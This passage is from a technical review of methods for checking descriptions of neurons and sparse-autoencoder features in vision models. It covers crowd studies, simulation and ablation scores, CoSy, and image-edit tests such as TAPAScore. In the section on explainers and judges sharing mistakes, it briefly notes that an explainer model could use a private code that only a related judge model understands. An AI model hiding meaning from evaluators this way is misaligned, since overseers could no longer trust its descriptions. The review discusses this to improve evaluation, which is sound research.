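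Longer descriptions would probably have scored higher, but workers would have had to mark each concept separately, so checking a description with four concepts would have cost about four times as much.

### Did SigLIP tip the scales?

SigLIP helped choose the programs, the images and, in two rows of the table, the marks. It also supplied the concept labels from which Linear Explanations learned its descriptions. If SigLIP wrongly detects a concept in certain images, the same mistake could produce a description and then raise that description's score.

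The SigLIP prior can outweigh even unanimous votes from three workers. The 2025 version limits SigLIP's probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%. If workers have a 23% error rate, three "yes" votes raise an image's probability from 0.1% to only about 4%, and three "no" votes lower it from 99.9% to only about 96%.

The choice of prior also affects Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect. With the uniform prior, the lead was 0.024 on ResNet-50 and 0.008 on ViT-B/16, and neither difference was statistically significant. With the SigLIP prior, the leads grew to 0.045 and 0.088, and both were significant. Linear Explanations' leads over the other three programs were significant with either prior.

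Another possible reason, besides favouritism, is that SigLIP's estimates reduce noise, which can reveal real differences that the workers' errors had hidden. MAIA doesn't use SigLIP, yet its score on ViT-B/16 also more than doubled with the SigLIP prior, from 0.056 to 0.126. The study collected three ratings for each of 180 images. In the researchers' tests, combining people's ratings with SigLIP was most accurate in that range, and people's ratings alone were best only above about 1,000 ratings per description.

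The researchers repeated the analysis with SigLIP 2 as the prior and got nearly the same results, but SigLIP 2 is a newer model of the same family and may share SigLIP's mistakes. A better check would have been to include the version of Linear Explanations that learns from ImageNet's own labels. In the automatic comparison, that version scored well above CLIP-Dissect on ViT-B/16 (0.270 compared with 0.185) and slightly below it on ResNet-50 (0.179 compared with 0.190). SigLIP also scored the descriptions in that comparison, but it wasn't used to write that version's descriptions. Linear Explanations therefore probably has a real advantage on ViT-B/16, while its lead over CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50 remains uncertain.

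### Better raters, other units and newer explainers

The workers each had more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%, but they earned five cents for a task that took about 15 seconds, or one second per image. The instructions told anyone who didn't know what a "ground beetle" was to search for pictures of one, which is hard to do in that time. When three of the researchers marked 150 images for each of the ten test units, their kappa was 0.774, almost twice the workers' 0.395. Paying more for careful raters could be worthwhile. If raters erred only 5% of the time, three "yes" votes would raise a concept's probability from a prior of 1% to about 99%, instead of 27%.

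Agreement was even lower in the main study, with a kappa of 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for the transformer. Descriptions such as "Undetermined Selectivity" probably contributed, because raters can't judge with confidence whether a photograph matches them. Lay raters may also favour simple descriptions over correct ones that require specialist knowledge. Checking a description of a feature in chest X-rays would require radiologists, whose time costs far more than $0.004 per image.

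The ranking may also not hold for other units. Both layers were close to the output of an ImageNet classifier, where units tend to respond to objects and animals. Network Dissection did poorly in the automatic comparison and wasn't included in the crowd study, but its list of textures, materials and scenes might suit earlier layers or a scene classifier better. The researchers also expect language-model programs to do better on SAE features. Each feature is closer to having a single meaning, so its top-activating images may represent it more fully.

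The language models in the study are old as well. In both the 2025 and 2026 versions of the paper, Describe-and-Dissect used Llama 3.1 8B and MAIA used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The results therefore don't show how an agent like MAIA would do with a current model, which could run better experiments and might write more consistent descriptions. Repeating the MAIA part of the study would be affordable, since its 200 descriptions cost about $181 to write and $432 ($2.16 each) to check.

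## Can models do the checking?

Paying people to judge thousands of images for every description is expensive. A model can do the same work for almost nothing, so researchers often use models to score descriptions written by other models. The four most common methods test different claims, so a description can pass one and fail another.

### Predicting the activations

Simulation compares the activations a model predicts from a description with the real ones. In the 2023 version for text, GPT-4 has to process every excerpt again for each new description, and Bills and colleagues tested each neuron on only about ten excerpts.

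Oikarinen and Weng adapted simulation to images in a way that makes large tests affordable. SigLIP converts each image $x$ into a vector $v_x$ once and stores it. For a new concept $c$, it only has to convert the text into a vector $t_c$ and compute

$$P(c \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(a\,(t_c \cdot v_x + b)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Oikarinen and Weng chose the constants $a$ and $b$ so that the results match ImageNet's human labels. The score is the correlation between the weighted sum of these probabilities and the unit's real activations on images set aside for testing, which for ImageNet means 10,000 images.

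Because the test images are a random sample of the dataset, a description loses points if the unit doesn't fire on images that fit the description, and also if it fires on images that don't.

Oikarinen and Weng also calculated an *ablation score*, which measures how much the errors in the predictions matter to the network. They replaced the unit's real activation with the predicted one and recorded the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is. If $L(x)$ is the normal loss on an image, $L_{\text{sim}}(x)$ the loss with the predicted activation, and $L_{\text{mean}}(x)$ the loss when the unit always has its average activation, the score is

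$$1 - \frac{\sum_x |L_{\text{sim}}(x) - L(x)|}{\sum_x |L_{\text{mean}}(x) - L(x)|}.$$

Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. The table shows both scores for a late layer of ResNet-50.

| Source of the descriptions | Correlation | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.014 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.022 |
| Linear Explanations, human labels | 0.292 | 0.043 |
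| Linear Explanations, SigLIP labels | 0.377 | 0.073 |

Both scores rank the methods the same way, but the ablation scores are much lower. Even the best descriptions undo only about 7% of the change in loss caused by fixing the unit at its average. Oikarinen and Weng found that the ablation score rises roughly with the square of the correlation, so a description with a mediocre correlation preserves very little of what the unit contributes to the network's answers.

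### Comparing words with the top images

CLIP similarity, one of the scores Ferrando and colleagues used in their steering experiments, needs only a few images. They took five new top-activating images, hid the patches where the feature was inactive, and averaged CLIP's similarity between the description and the visible patches.

A high score means that the images on which the feature fires most strongly show the described thing, such as an otter. This supports the claim that the feature fires *only* on otters, at least near the top of its range. It can't support the claim that the feature fires on *all* otters, because nobody checks the other images for otters. The description "animal" fits the same five images, so this check doesn't directly penalize it for being too broad. The scores are also close together, as the steering controls showed.

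Mask comparison, the overlap score in the same experiments, measures how closely where the feature fires matches the description. It is the intersection over union of the feature's active patches and the region that a segmentation model marks when given the description, again averaged over five top-activating images. If a feature fires on the 20 patches that show a dog's face, and the whole dog covers 60 patches, "dog face" scores 1 and "dog" scores 20/60, or 0.33.

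This check is therefore good at catching a description that names too large a region, but bad at catching a category that is too broad, because "otter" and "animal" mark the same patches in a picture of an otter. It can also miss context that a description leaves out. The grass neuron from the beginning does not respond to empty lawns, but "grass" would still produce nearly the right mask on its top images. A better description, "grass near animals", might score lower if the segmentation model marked the animals as well.

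Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, score descriptions by the correlation between the mask and the activations, which accounts for activation strength. They first tried having GPT-4o predict each image region's activation, but it could not locate objects precisely enough, so they used a segmentation model, Grounded SAM 2. GPT-4o's descriptions of 800 LLaVA 1.5 neurons that respond mainly to images scored 0.160 on average.

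When GPT-4o described the neurons from five random images instead of top-activating ones, the average dropped only to 0.140. GPT-4o could still see where each neuron fired in those images, so it had some evidence to work from. But top-activating images should be far more informative, and for neurons that respond to text, the same change lowered the score from 0.240 to 0.149. The small gap for images suggests the mask score is too crude to detect much of the difference in description quality.

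### Drawing the described thing

The checks so far start from existing photographs, whereas *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) starts from the description. An image generator, usually Stable Diffusion XL, draws about 50 pictures of what the description names. The network then processes these pictures and a set of control photographs, typically the validation images of the dataset it was trained on. If the description is right, the generated pictures should activate the unit more than the controls do.

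CoSy measures the difference in two ways. One is the AUC that INVERT uses, here the chance that a random generated picture activates the unit more than a random control photograph. The other is the mean activation difference,

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\bar a_{\text{generated}} - \bar a_{\text{control}}}{s_{\text{control}}},$$

where $\bar a$ is an average activation and $s_{\text{control}}$ is the standard deviation of the activations on the control photographs. On the output units of four classifiers, the correct class names had average AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99, while randomly chosen names had averages between 0.44 and 0.49.

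CoSy tests whether the unit fires on whatever fits the description. If someone describes an otter unit as "animal", the image generator will probably produce mostly other animals, the unit won't fire on them, and the description will score badly. The test doesn't quite establish that the unit fires on *all* otters, because a generator tends to produce typical ones.

The pictures can't reveal anything that activates the unit but is missing from the description, because the generator only draws what the description names. If the unit that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes is described as "dog faces", the generator draws 50 dogs and no cupcakes. Some control photographs may show cupcakes, but they hardly affect the score. Even if 100 of 50,000 controls show cupcakes and all 100 activate the unit more than any dog does, the AUC falls only from 1 to 0.998. Both of CoSy's formulas also failed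 to detect overly narrow descriptions in tests by Oikarinen and colleagues.

This probably explains part of a large discrepancy between CoSy and simulation. For the same layer of ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect's descriptions have an average AUC of 0.95 under CoSy but a correlation of only 0.187 under simulation. The scales differ, and Kopf and colleagues tested only 50 units, but a reader who saw only the AUC would think that describing this layer was nearly a solved problem.

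The scoring formula and the image generator both affect which program scores highest. INVERT had the highest AUC on most of the six networks that Kopf and colleagues tested, but they point out that it also chooses its descriptions by AUC. By mean activation difference, CLIP-Dissect did better on all the convolutional networks. MILAN's AUCs were between 0.44 and 0.65, close to guessing. Some of its descriptions, such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", are hard for an image generator to draw. Kopf and colleagues reply that an explanation should be understandable, which is a fair objection to "similar patterns". But some units do respond to white backgrounds, and CoSy might give "white areas" a low score even though it would be a good description of them.

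| Check | Images used | Claim tested | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation on a full dataset | Random images | Fires on all of it, and only on it | Anything the dataset lacks |
| CLIP similarity | Top-activating images | Fires only on it | Descriptions that are too broad |
| Mask comparison | Top-activating images | Fires only where it appears | Categories that are too broad |
| CoSy | Generated images and controls | Fires on typical examples of it | Other things that activate the unit |

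None of the four scores tests what the unit makes the network do. The ablation score comes closest, but it measures only how much of the unit's effect the description preserves.

### Captions in place of images

The language-model version of simulation can also work for vision if the images are first translated into text. In the most detailed attempt, published by Chiaburu and colleagues in September 2026, LLaVA 1.5 captions image patches, as described earlier, and is prompted to describe only visible textures, shapes and colours. A language model from Google's Gemma family reads 80 captions, each with the feature's activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes one sentence about what the active patches have in common. It then uses that sentence to predict an activation for each of 160 new captions.

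One of their examples shows how the procedure can go wrong in a way the score doesn't reveal. Gemma described a feature as responding to "green vegetation", and its predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with the real activations. But the captions it had read included one of a grassy field, with an activation of 5, and one of a cloudy blue sky, with an activation of 6. The sky patch may have contained leaves that the caption left out, or the feature may respond to outdoor backgrounds in general. The score can't show which is true, because a description that separates backgrounds from birds will predict most of the patches well in either case.

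Chiaburu and colleagues ran a small user study to find out whether the scores match human judgment. Participants saw the images themselves, with activations simplified to low, medium and high. They wrote descriptions of two features, one for branches and one for water, and used each description to predict the activations on ten new images. The study took 25 minutes on average, and 16 of the 21 participants gave usable descriptions.

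| Feature | Gemma's score | Participants' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 |

Gemma did better than the average participant on both features, even though it saw only captions. Chiaburu and colleagues then scored each image and compared Gemma's scores with the participants'. The correlation was 0.62 over 14 images, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true relationship could be anything from very weak to very strong.

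The comparison also shows only that people tended to predict well on the same images as Gemma. With just two features, it can't show whether Gemma would rank a hundred features, or five descriptions of one feature, in the same order as people would, which matters more for choosing descriptions. Some of the correlation may even come from the difference between the two features, since water was easier for everyone.

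The other six of the 20 images were excluded from the comparison because the feature did not activate on any of their patches, which leaves the correlation undefined. Such images can still show that a description is too broad. Gemma correctly predicted no activation on four of the six, and seven of the 16 participants did so on all or nearly all of them. Chiaburu and colleagues noticed that those seven had written more detailed descriptions than the rest.

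As reported earlier, shuffling the captions removed the correlation with the real activations, so Gemma doesn't get its scores just by guessing a typical pattern of high and low numbers. But it could pass this control and still miss a lot, because captions are a lossy summary of an image. LLaVA can write up to 100 tokens about a small square cut from its surroundings, and in the published examples it uses some of them for remarks such as that the atmosphere is serene.

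Lost information can make the score too low or too high. If a feature responds to a fine texture that LLaVA's captions leave out, no description based on those captions can capture it, and the feature will look uninterpretable. If LLaVA describes every green blur as leaves, the description and the predictions will both rely on the same mistake, and the score will be too high. Chiaburu and colleagues accept that a low score may not be caused by the feature itself.

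Results with different Gemma models suggest that the captions may be a bottleneck. On one set of features, the average score rose from 0.20 with a model of 2 billion parameters to 0.33 with one of 4 billion, but the largest model, with 26 billion, also scored 0.33. Giving the images directly to a current vision-language model, as Chiaburu and colleagues also suggest, is therefore more promising than giving the same captions to a larger model.

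### Measures that skip the description

Researchers often judge SAEs by measures that don't involve descriptions. Chiaburu and colleagues found that none of six such measures correlated strongly with their simulation score across 27 combinations of SAE, vision model and dataset. The six included how well the SAE rebuilds the original activations, the share of features active at once, *coherence* (the highest similarity between the directions of any two features) and the *monosemanticity score* (how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another).

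Including the simulation score, there are 21 pairs of measures, and only three had a correlation stronger than 0.6. Two of those three correlations were the opposite of what theory predicts. SAEs with fewer active features had more features that nearly duplicated each other, although in theory a good SAE has both few active features and clearly distinct directions. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure can replace testing whether people can interpret the features.

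That conclusion is reasonable, but the correlations are weaker evidence for it than they look. The study used only three types of SAE, and the type largely determined how many features were active, so the 27 combinations are far from independent. One measure, the share of feature pairs that ever fire on the same image, had its maximum value in 23 of the 27 cases, so it could hardly correlate with anything.

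The monosemanticity score has a more basic problem in the form used here. For $n$ images, it is

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{l \neq i} a_i\,a_l\,s_{il},$$

where $a_i$ is the feature's activation on image $i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $s_{il}$ is the similarity of images $i$ and $l$. The sum grows with the number of images that activate the feature, but the divisor counts all pairs of images. An ideal otter feature that fires fully on 100 of 10,000 images would score about 0.0001 even if all the otter photographs were identical. The score therefore rewards features that fire often. This may be why the SAEs with the fewest active features had some of the lowest monosemanticity scores and the highest average simulation scores. Dividing by the total weight of the pairs, $\sum a_i a_l$, would remove the problem.

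Measures for language-model SAEs have similar weaknesses. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited the standard collection of these measures and found two that researchers should stop using at their usual settings, while the others were noisier than people had assumed. Simulation and similar scores don't solve this, because they measure the quality of descriptions, not of SAEs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), random baselines scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, so a good description of a feature doesn't prove that training discovered something important.

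### When the explainer and the judge share a mistake

The worry about SigLIP in the crowd study applies even more when no people are involved. If the explainer and the judge both mistake otters for beavers, the description "beavers" will get a perfect score for a unit that fires on otters, and it will mislead readers. Oikarinen and Weng therefore recommend different models as explainer and judge. They add that an explainer could use a private code that only a related model understands.

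Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 as both explainer and judge, and Chiaburu and colleagues used the same Gemma model for both. Oikarinen and Weng used two different SigLIP models, which is better but not fully independent. This may have affected their results. On all five networks they tested, descriptions learned from SigLIP's labels scored higher than those learned from human labels. They suggest this is partly because the explainer and the judge match words to images in similar ways. The human labels also include terms such as "leporid", a member of the rabbit and hare family, which a model may not match to a picture of a rabbit.

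The SigLIP version may also have done better because it could choose from a much longer list of concepts. Its advantage persisted when Oikarinen and Weng replaced the judge with a model from another family, so a quirk of SigLIP is less likely to be the main cause. But models from different families may have learned the same mistakes from similar captions on the web. Giving both versions the same list of concepts and having people judge a sample of the images would separate these explanations better than adding a third model.

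The explainer and the judge in Chiaburu and colleagues' procedure are also linked because both depend on LLaVA's captions. Using a different language model for each role would not remove this link.

### Judges with imperfect vision

A strong argument for model judges is that they need little computation. Once SigLIP has converted the images, each new concept needs only one more text vector. Converting the images took Oikarinen and Weng about half an hour with the model that wrote their descriptions. SigLIP also gives the same answer every time, whereas crowd workers often disagreed with one another, but a consistent answer can still be wrong.

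Vision-language models can judge more complicated descriptions than SigLIP can, but their answers vary. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average was 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on questions about text.

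These figures probably exaggerate how often a judge would err, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already failed. Deciding whether a photograph shows a dog is also easier than counting mugs without steam. The results are more relevant to descriptions that involve numbers, positions or small details, such as "a row of thin vertical lines". *HumanSightBench* (2026), another benchmark, also found that models were consistently weak on 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people.

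As with crowd workers, even small error rates matter when a concept is rare. If 100 of 10,000 images show otters and a judge errs on 2% of all images, two thirds of its positive marks will be wrong, and a perfect description will get a correlation of only about 0.56. This is still much better than the result with crowd workers, so model errors are no reason to prefer a cheap crowd. But because of these errors, a low score doesn't prove that a description is bad.

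Some of these errors may be easy to fix. Given four tries, the best five models in the exam solved every group of related questions at least once, so they often had the ability but used it unreliably. Asking the same judge several times and combining the answers should remove errors of this kind, but not errors the judge makes consistently, such as mistaking beavers for otters.

### Searching for images that refute a description

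All four checks use images that someone chose without looking for mistakes in the description. A more demanding test would use the images most likely to prove the description wrong. Most work on such tests concerns text. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) observe that automatic descriptions tend to be too broad and to overlook that a feature can have several meanings. To expose these problems, they look for "close negatives", sentences similar to the activating ones that don't activate the feature.

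The equivalent for the otter unit would be photographs that resemble its top-activating images but do not activate it. A small random sample will usually contain no beavers, as shown earlier, so "otters and beavers" will score as well as "otters". A harder test could combine 25 photographs of otters with the 25 non-activating photographs that look most like otters. If most of the non-activating photographs show beavers, the precision of "otters and beavers" will fall to little more than one half, while the precision of "otters" stays at 1. The forced-choice test by Gu and colleagues relies on the same principle, using pairs of similar images.

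A description is too narrow if some images activate the unit but don't fit the description. Close negatives can't reveal such images, but a judge can find them by going through the activating images, including those with moderate activations, and removing everything that fits. For the unit described as "dog faces", the cupcakes would remain. The images need to come from a varied collection of photographs, because an image generator would draw a cupcake only if someone had already thought of cupcakes.

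*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses a language model to test supposed "reasoning" features. The model proposes what a feature detects, then writes two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that should activate the feature, and paraphrases of activating text that should fail to activate it. The researchers measure the feature's activation on each text, and the model uses the results to revise its interpretation. Agents such as MAIA could do the same with edited images if their instructions tell them to look for failures as well as confirmations.

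A description that survives both searches is still of limited use if it fits other features equally well. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends checking whether a description distinguishes a feature from its neighbours, as well as testing it on close negatives. In vision, a judge could be asked which of several feather features the description "bird feathers" belongs to. If the judge can't tell, the description may be true of all of them, but someone who wants to switch off one particular feature won't know which to choose.

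Scores from such searches aren't comparable with scores from a random sample, because the search deliberately collects the hardest cases. A model judge is also most likely to be wrong on these cases. A judge that easily separates otters from cars may confuse otters with beavers, and then a correct description will seem to fail. Only the judge's marks need checking, because the network computes the unit's activation exactly. A search usually leaves a few dozen images, so a careful person can check them, or a specialist if the description concerns X-rays.

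## Does the feature respond to the described thing or to something that accompanies it?

Searching photographs for counterexamples works only if they contain some, and many things rarely appear apart. Klotz and colleagues looked for the SAE feature that best matched the label "sports ball" in MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Of the four images that activated it most, two clearly show a tennis ball and one has no visible ball, but all four relate to tennis. The feature probably responds to tennis scenes rather than balls.

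A description that makes this kind of mistake can still score well on ordinary photographs. Suppose a feature fires on exactly the 100 tennis scenes among 10,000 photographs. A ball is visible in 90 of those scenes and in 10 other photographs. The description "ball" then has a precision and recall of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.90, far higher than the averages for real descriptions in earlier sections, even though the ball has no effect on the feature. If balls appeared in all the tennis scenes and nowhere else, "ball" and "tennis" would get the same score however many of these photographs someone checked.

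Editing an image can separate the described thing from what accompanies it. If someone erases the ball from a tennis photograph but leaves the court, player and racket, a feature that responds to balls should stop firing, while one that responds to tennis should still fire. Adding a ball to a photograph of a kitchen tests whether a ball is enough to make the feature fire without the tennis.

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they look for the brain region that represents a concept. *From Activation to Specificity* (2026) presents a system that removes the concept from images, keeps the rest, and uses a model of the brain to predict how each region would respond. Without this step, a large fraction of the regions the system identified would have been false positives.

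### Pairs of images that differ in one thing

The two collections of image pairs by Klotz and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, test SAE features in this way. The first, synCUB, uses photographs of birds with human labels for attributes such as bill colour. The researchers gave the image editor Flux2 a photograph to edit and a second photograph of a bird with the desired attribute. They told it to change only that attribute and to preserve the bird's identity, pose and background. Each edit replaces one attribute with another, such as a solid breast pattern with a spotted one. The final collection has 2,933 pairs covering 43 attributes.

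The second collection, synCOCO, has 2,534 pairs made from MS-COCO photographs. For each pair, Flux2 removed every instance of one kind of object, such as all the umbrellas. The researchers removed objects because adding them would often look unrealistic, like a car in a dining room.

### Matching a concept to a group of features

Most methods in earlier sections start from a unit and look for words. Klotz and colleagues start from a labelled concept and look for features, because an SAE may split one concept across several of them. Their procedure, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, treats a feature as on if its activation is above zero and builds a group step by step:

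1. Pick the feature that best matches the images labelled with the concept.
2. Set aside the labelled images on which that feature fires.
3. Pick the feature that best matches the labelled images that remain, and add it to the group.
4. Repeat until the group has three features or another one would not improve its F1 score.

The group counts as on if at least one of its features fires, so the features are joined by OR. (One equation in the paper has the symbol for AND, but the algorithm and the text use OR.) An OR can add images that earlier features missed, but it can't remove false alarms. The researchers therefore choose features by a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision $P$ than to recall $R$:

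$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,P\,R}{0.25\,P + R}.$$

Suppose 100 images show horses. Feature A fires on 60 of them and on nothing else, while feature C fires on 90 of them and on 40 images without horses. C has the higher F1 score (0.78 compared with 0.75), but A has the higher $F_{0.5}$ (0.88 compared with 0.73), so the procedure picks A. If feature B fires on 35 of the remaining horse images and on 5 images without horses, A and B together reach an F1 of 0.95. No group that includes C can exceed an F1 of 0.83, because C's 40 false positives remain.

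Joining features with OR doesn't suit every kind of split. Klotz and colleagues give the example of "striped belly", which an SAE might divide into one feature for stripes and one for bellies. Detecting that concept requires both features to fire, and an OR would also include striped wings and plain bellies.

The *matching score* is the average F1 over all concepts. A larger SAE has more features to choose from, so some will match a concept by chance. To correct for this, Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size with random weights.

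### Scoring the response to an edit

The edited pairs then show whether a group responds to its concept. Let $g_c(x)$ be 1 if any feature in the group for concept $c$ fires on image $x$, and 0 otherwise. If $\hat x$ is the edited version of $x$, the response is

$$\delta_c = g_c(\hat x) - g_c(x),$$

which is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if nothing changes. Averaging over all pairs gives $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ for the concepts that the edits added and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ for those they removed. The final score, called TAPAScore, is

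$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

Suppose 100 edits turn a solid breast into a spotted one. If the "spotted" group switches on in 40 pairs and off in 5, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.35. If the "solid" group switches off in 30 pairs and on in 10, $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.20, and the score is 0.55. The highest possible score is 2 on synCUB but 1 on synCOCO, because synCOCO has no additions, so scores from the two aren't directly comparable.

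A score of zero can have several causes. The group for "sports ball" would get zero if it kept firing on the tennis court after the ball was gone, or if it had never fired on these images. The score also doesn't measure activation strength, so a large drop that stops just above zero counts as no change.

### Better matches, worse responses

Klotz and colleagues trained four types of SAE on CLIP's representations of whole images, with 128 to 4,096 features. TopK keeps the 32 largest activations for each image, and BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of images. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold, and Matryoshka trains nested sets of features. The table shows how the two scores changed as the SAEs grew.

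| SAE type | Birds, matching | Birds, response to edits | Scenes, matching | Scenes, response to edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Best at 512 | Similar to matching | Stable or rising | Falls beyond about 1,024 |
| Matryoshka | Best at 256 | Similar to matching | Stable or rising | Best at 2,048, but low overall |
| TopK | Best at 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Rises, then levels off | Falls beyond about 1,024 |
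| JumpReLU | Rises from 256 to 4,096 | Roughly stable | Rises, then levels off | Falls only at 4,096 |

TopK on birds is the clearest case. As the SAE grew towards 2,048 features, its groups matched the labels better but responded worse when the labelled attribute changed. The larger SAEs apparently had more features that occurred alongside an attribute in the photographs without depending on it.

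Competition between features may also contribute. In a TopK SAE, a feature can switch off because an edit strengthened others, even if its own input stayed the same. JumpReLU has no fixed limit on active features and declined least, which fits this explanation, but Klotz and colleagues didn't test it.

They conclude that moderate sizes are the best compromise. This is reasonable for CLIP, but the decline was milder with DINOv2, where Matryoshka's response on birds was best at the largest sizes. The SAEs were also small. Ferrando and colleagues' SAEs had 8,192 features and were trained on ImageNet, so the best size for SAEs like theirs could be quite different.

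The matching score can't replace the edits. Across types and sizes, the two scores rose together on birds, but on everyday scenes the correlation was close to zero for groups of features and negative for single features.

### Trained, untrained and random

Klotz and colleagues also checked whether their scores and three existing ones distinguish trained SAEs from two baselines, an untrained SAE and random activations. Their matching score dropped clearly for both baselines, and TAPAScore fell to nearly zero.

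The monosemanticity score barely changed. A second score, FMS, which is based on a predictor trained to relate features to concepts, barely changed on birds but dropped on everyday scenes. The third, CKNNA, measures whether images close together in the original model stay close together in the SAE. It was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

So only the researchers' own scores passed on both datasets. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other metrics, since CKNNA was never a test of meaning, and the monosemanticity score rates single features, but Klotz and colleagues averaged it over the whole SAE. TAPAScore was also bound to pass the part of the test that uses random activations. These don't depend on the image, so groups switch on about as often as they switch off, and the average is close to zero. The untrained SAE is a more serious test because its activations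 do depend on the image.

### When the edit changes too much

Because image editors can make unintended changes, Klotz and colleagues trained a classifier on the original photographs and flagged a pair for review if the classifier got the edited concept wrong in either image. They flagged 54% of the synCUB pairs and 72% of the synCOCO pairs.

For synCUB, people reviewed only the flagged pairs and removed 130. For synCOCO, they also reviewed all 2,504 pairs that had passed the classifier. They rejected 36.1% of these, mostly because part of the object was still there, so an automatic check alone would have been inadequate.

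The researchers then mixed 150 flagged and 150 unflagged pairs from each collection and reviewed them again without knowing which were which. For synCUB, they rejected 20.7% of the flagged pairs and 10.7% of the unflagged ones, and estimate that about 10% of the collection is still faulty. The true figure may be slightly higher, because the original review had removed only about 8% of the flagged pairs. The paper's description of the review also suggests that some synCUB pairs remained in the collection even though the edit had also changed another attribute.

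Klotz and colleagues also measured how often groups switched on or off when the edit should not have affected their concept. The average was 0.12 on synCOCO and 0.21 on synCUB, which they call low, though 0.21 means that about one in five of these groups changed. Such changes shouldn't raise TAPAScore much if they go equally in both directions, but they show that the edits' effects were not perfectly isolated. Flux2 may have altered more than it should, or related concepts such as "yellow head" and "yellow throat" may share features. Having Flux2 reproduce each photograph unchanged would show how much of the switching comes from the editing process.

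Another automatic check measures where the image changed. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses a segmentation model to outline the object that the edit should affect. After aligning the two images, the method requires enough change inside the outline and very little outside it. This would detect an altered background, but not a change to the shape of a bird's bill when only its colour was meant to change.

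Even a perfect edit can support a description that is too specific. One group of features matched the attribute "orange upperparts", but several of the images that activated it most showed birds with orange *underparts*. The group seems to respond to orange plumage in general. Painting a bird's back orange would activate such a group, and the description would pass the test. Revealing the mistake would take a second edit that makes only the underparts orange.

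### From the image to the output

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) studies a model that plans a car's path. A stop sign was inserted into the front camera's image, while the car's past motion and intended route stayed the same. Several SAE features changed, and the model planned for the car to travel a shorter distance.

The edit shows that the sign affected both the features and the plan, but the features themselves may not have affected the plan. Testing whether they did requires changing their activations directly, as the first section explained.

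Ablation scoring, described earlier, does this with the activations predicted from a description. The best descriptions scored only 0.073, where a score of 0 means doing no better than always predicting the average.

A rough calculation explains why a correlation of 0.377 produces such a low score. Oikarinen and Weng first rescale the predictions to fit the unit's range. After the best rescaling, predictions with a correlation of $r$ still have errors about $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times as large as those from always predicting the average. If the change in loss is proportional to the size of the error, the ablation score is about

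$$1 - \sqrt{1 - r^2}.$$

For $r = 0.377$ this gives 0.074, almost exactly the published figure. By the same formula, a description would need a correlation of about 0.87 to score 0.5.

A high ablation score would still not show that the description names the unit's effect. If "tennis scenes" predicted a unit's activations perfectly, the description would score 1 whether the unit made the network more likely to answer "racket" or "tennis ball". The loss also depends only on the probability of the correct class, so the score doesn't reflect shifts in probability between two wrong answers.

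### Describing what a neuron adds to the output

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) describes neurons by what they contribute to the output. Switching a neuron off is a poor way to measure this contribution, because many of CLIP's neurons encode the same concept and others compensate for the missing one.

The researchers therefore follow one path through the network, from the neuron through the later attention heads (the parts that combine information from different patches) to the output. For neuron $n$ and image $x$, the contribution is

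$$\phi_n(x) = \sum_h \sum_i p_i(x)\,a_{h,i}(x)\,P\,W_h\,w_n.$$

Here $p_i(x)$ is the neuron's activation on patch $i$, and $a_{h,i}(x)$ is head $h$'s attention weight on that patch. The other terms don't depend on the image. The vector $w_n$ is what the neuron adds to the model's representation, and the matrices $W_h$ and $P$ map it through the head and into the output.

Replacing these contributions with their averages for all the neurons in one layer left CLIP with 29.6% accuracy on ImageNet. Replacing the neurons' activations instead, which allowed the rest of the network to compensate, left it with 52.3%. Switching the neurons off would therefore have understated their role.

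Each CLIP neuron's contribution lies mostly along one direction and is significant for fewer than 2% of images. Because CLIP places images and text in the same space, Gandelsman and colleagues can approximate this direction with a weighted sum of text vectors. For one neuron, the top words were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", so a picture of a yacht can push CLIP's output towards cars.

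The researchers tested the descriptions by using them to fool CLIP. They looked for words that shared neurons with the wrong class, then used an image generator to make pictures of the right class that included the things those words described. In a task with dogs and deer, an average of 22.7 out of 100 pictures fooled CLIP, compared with 0.3 when they used random neurons. In four other tasks, the average was between 5.3 and 8.0. The descriptions clearly contain information about the output, but a few words don't fully describe a neuron's effect. It took about 128 texts per neuron to bring CLIP close to its normal accuracy, and the method leaves out any effect a neuron has on where later heads attend.

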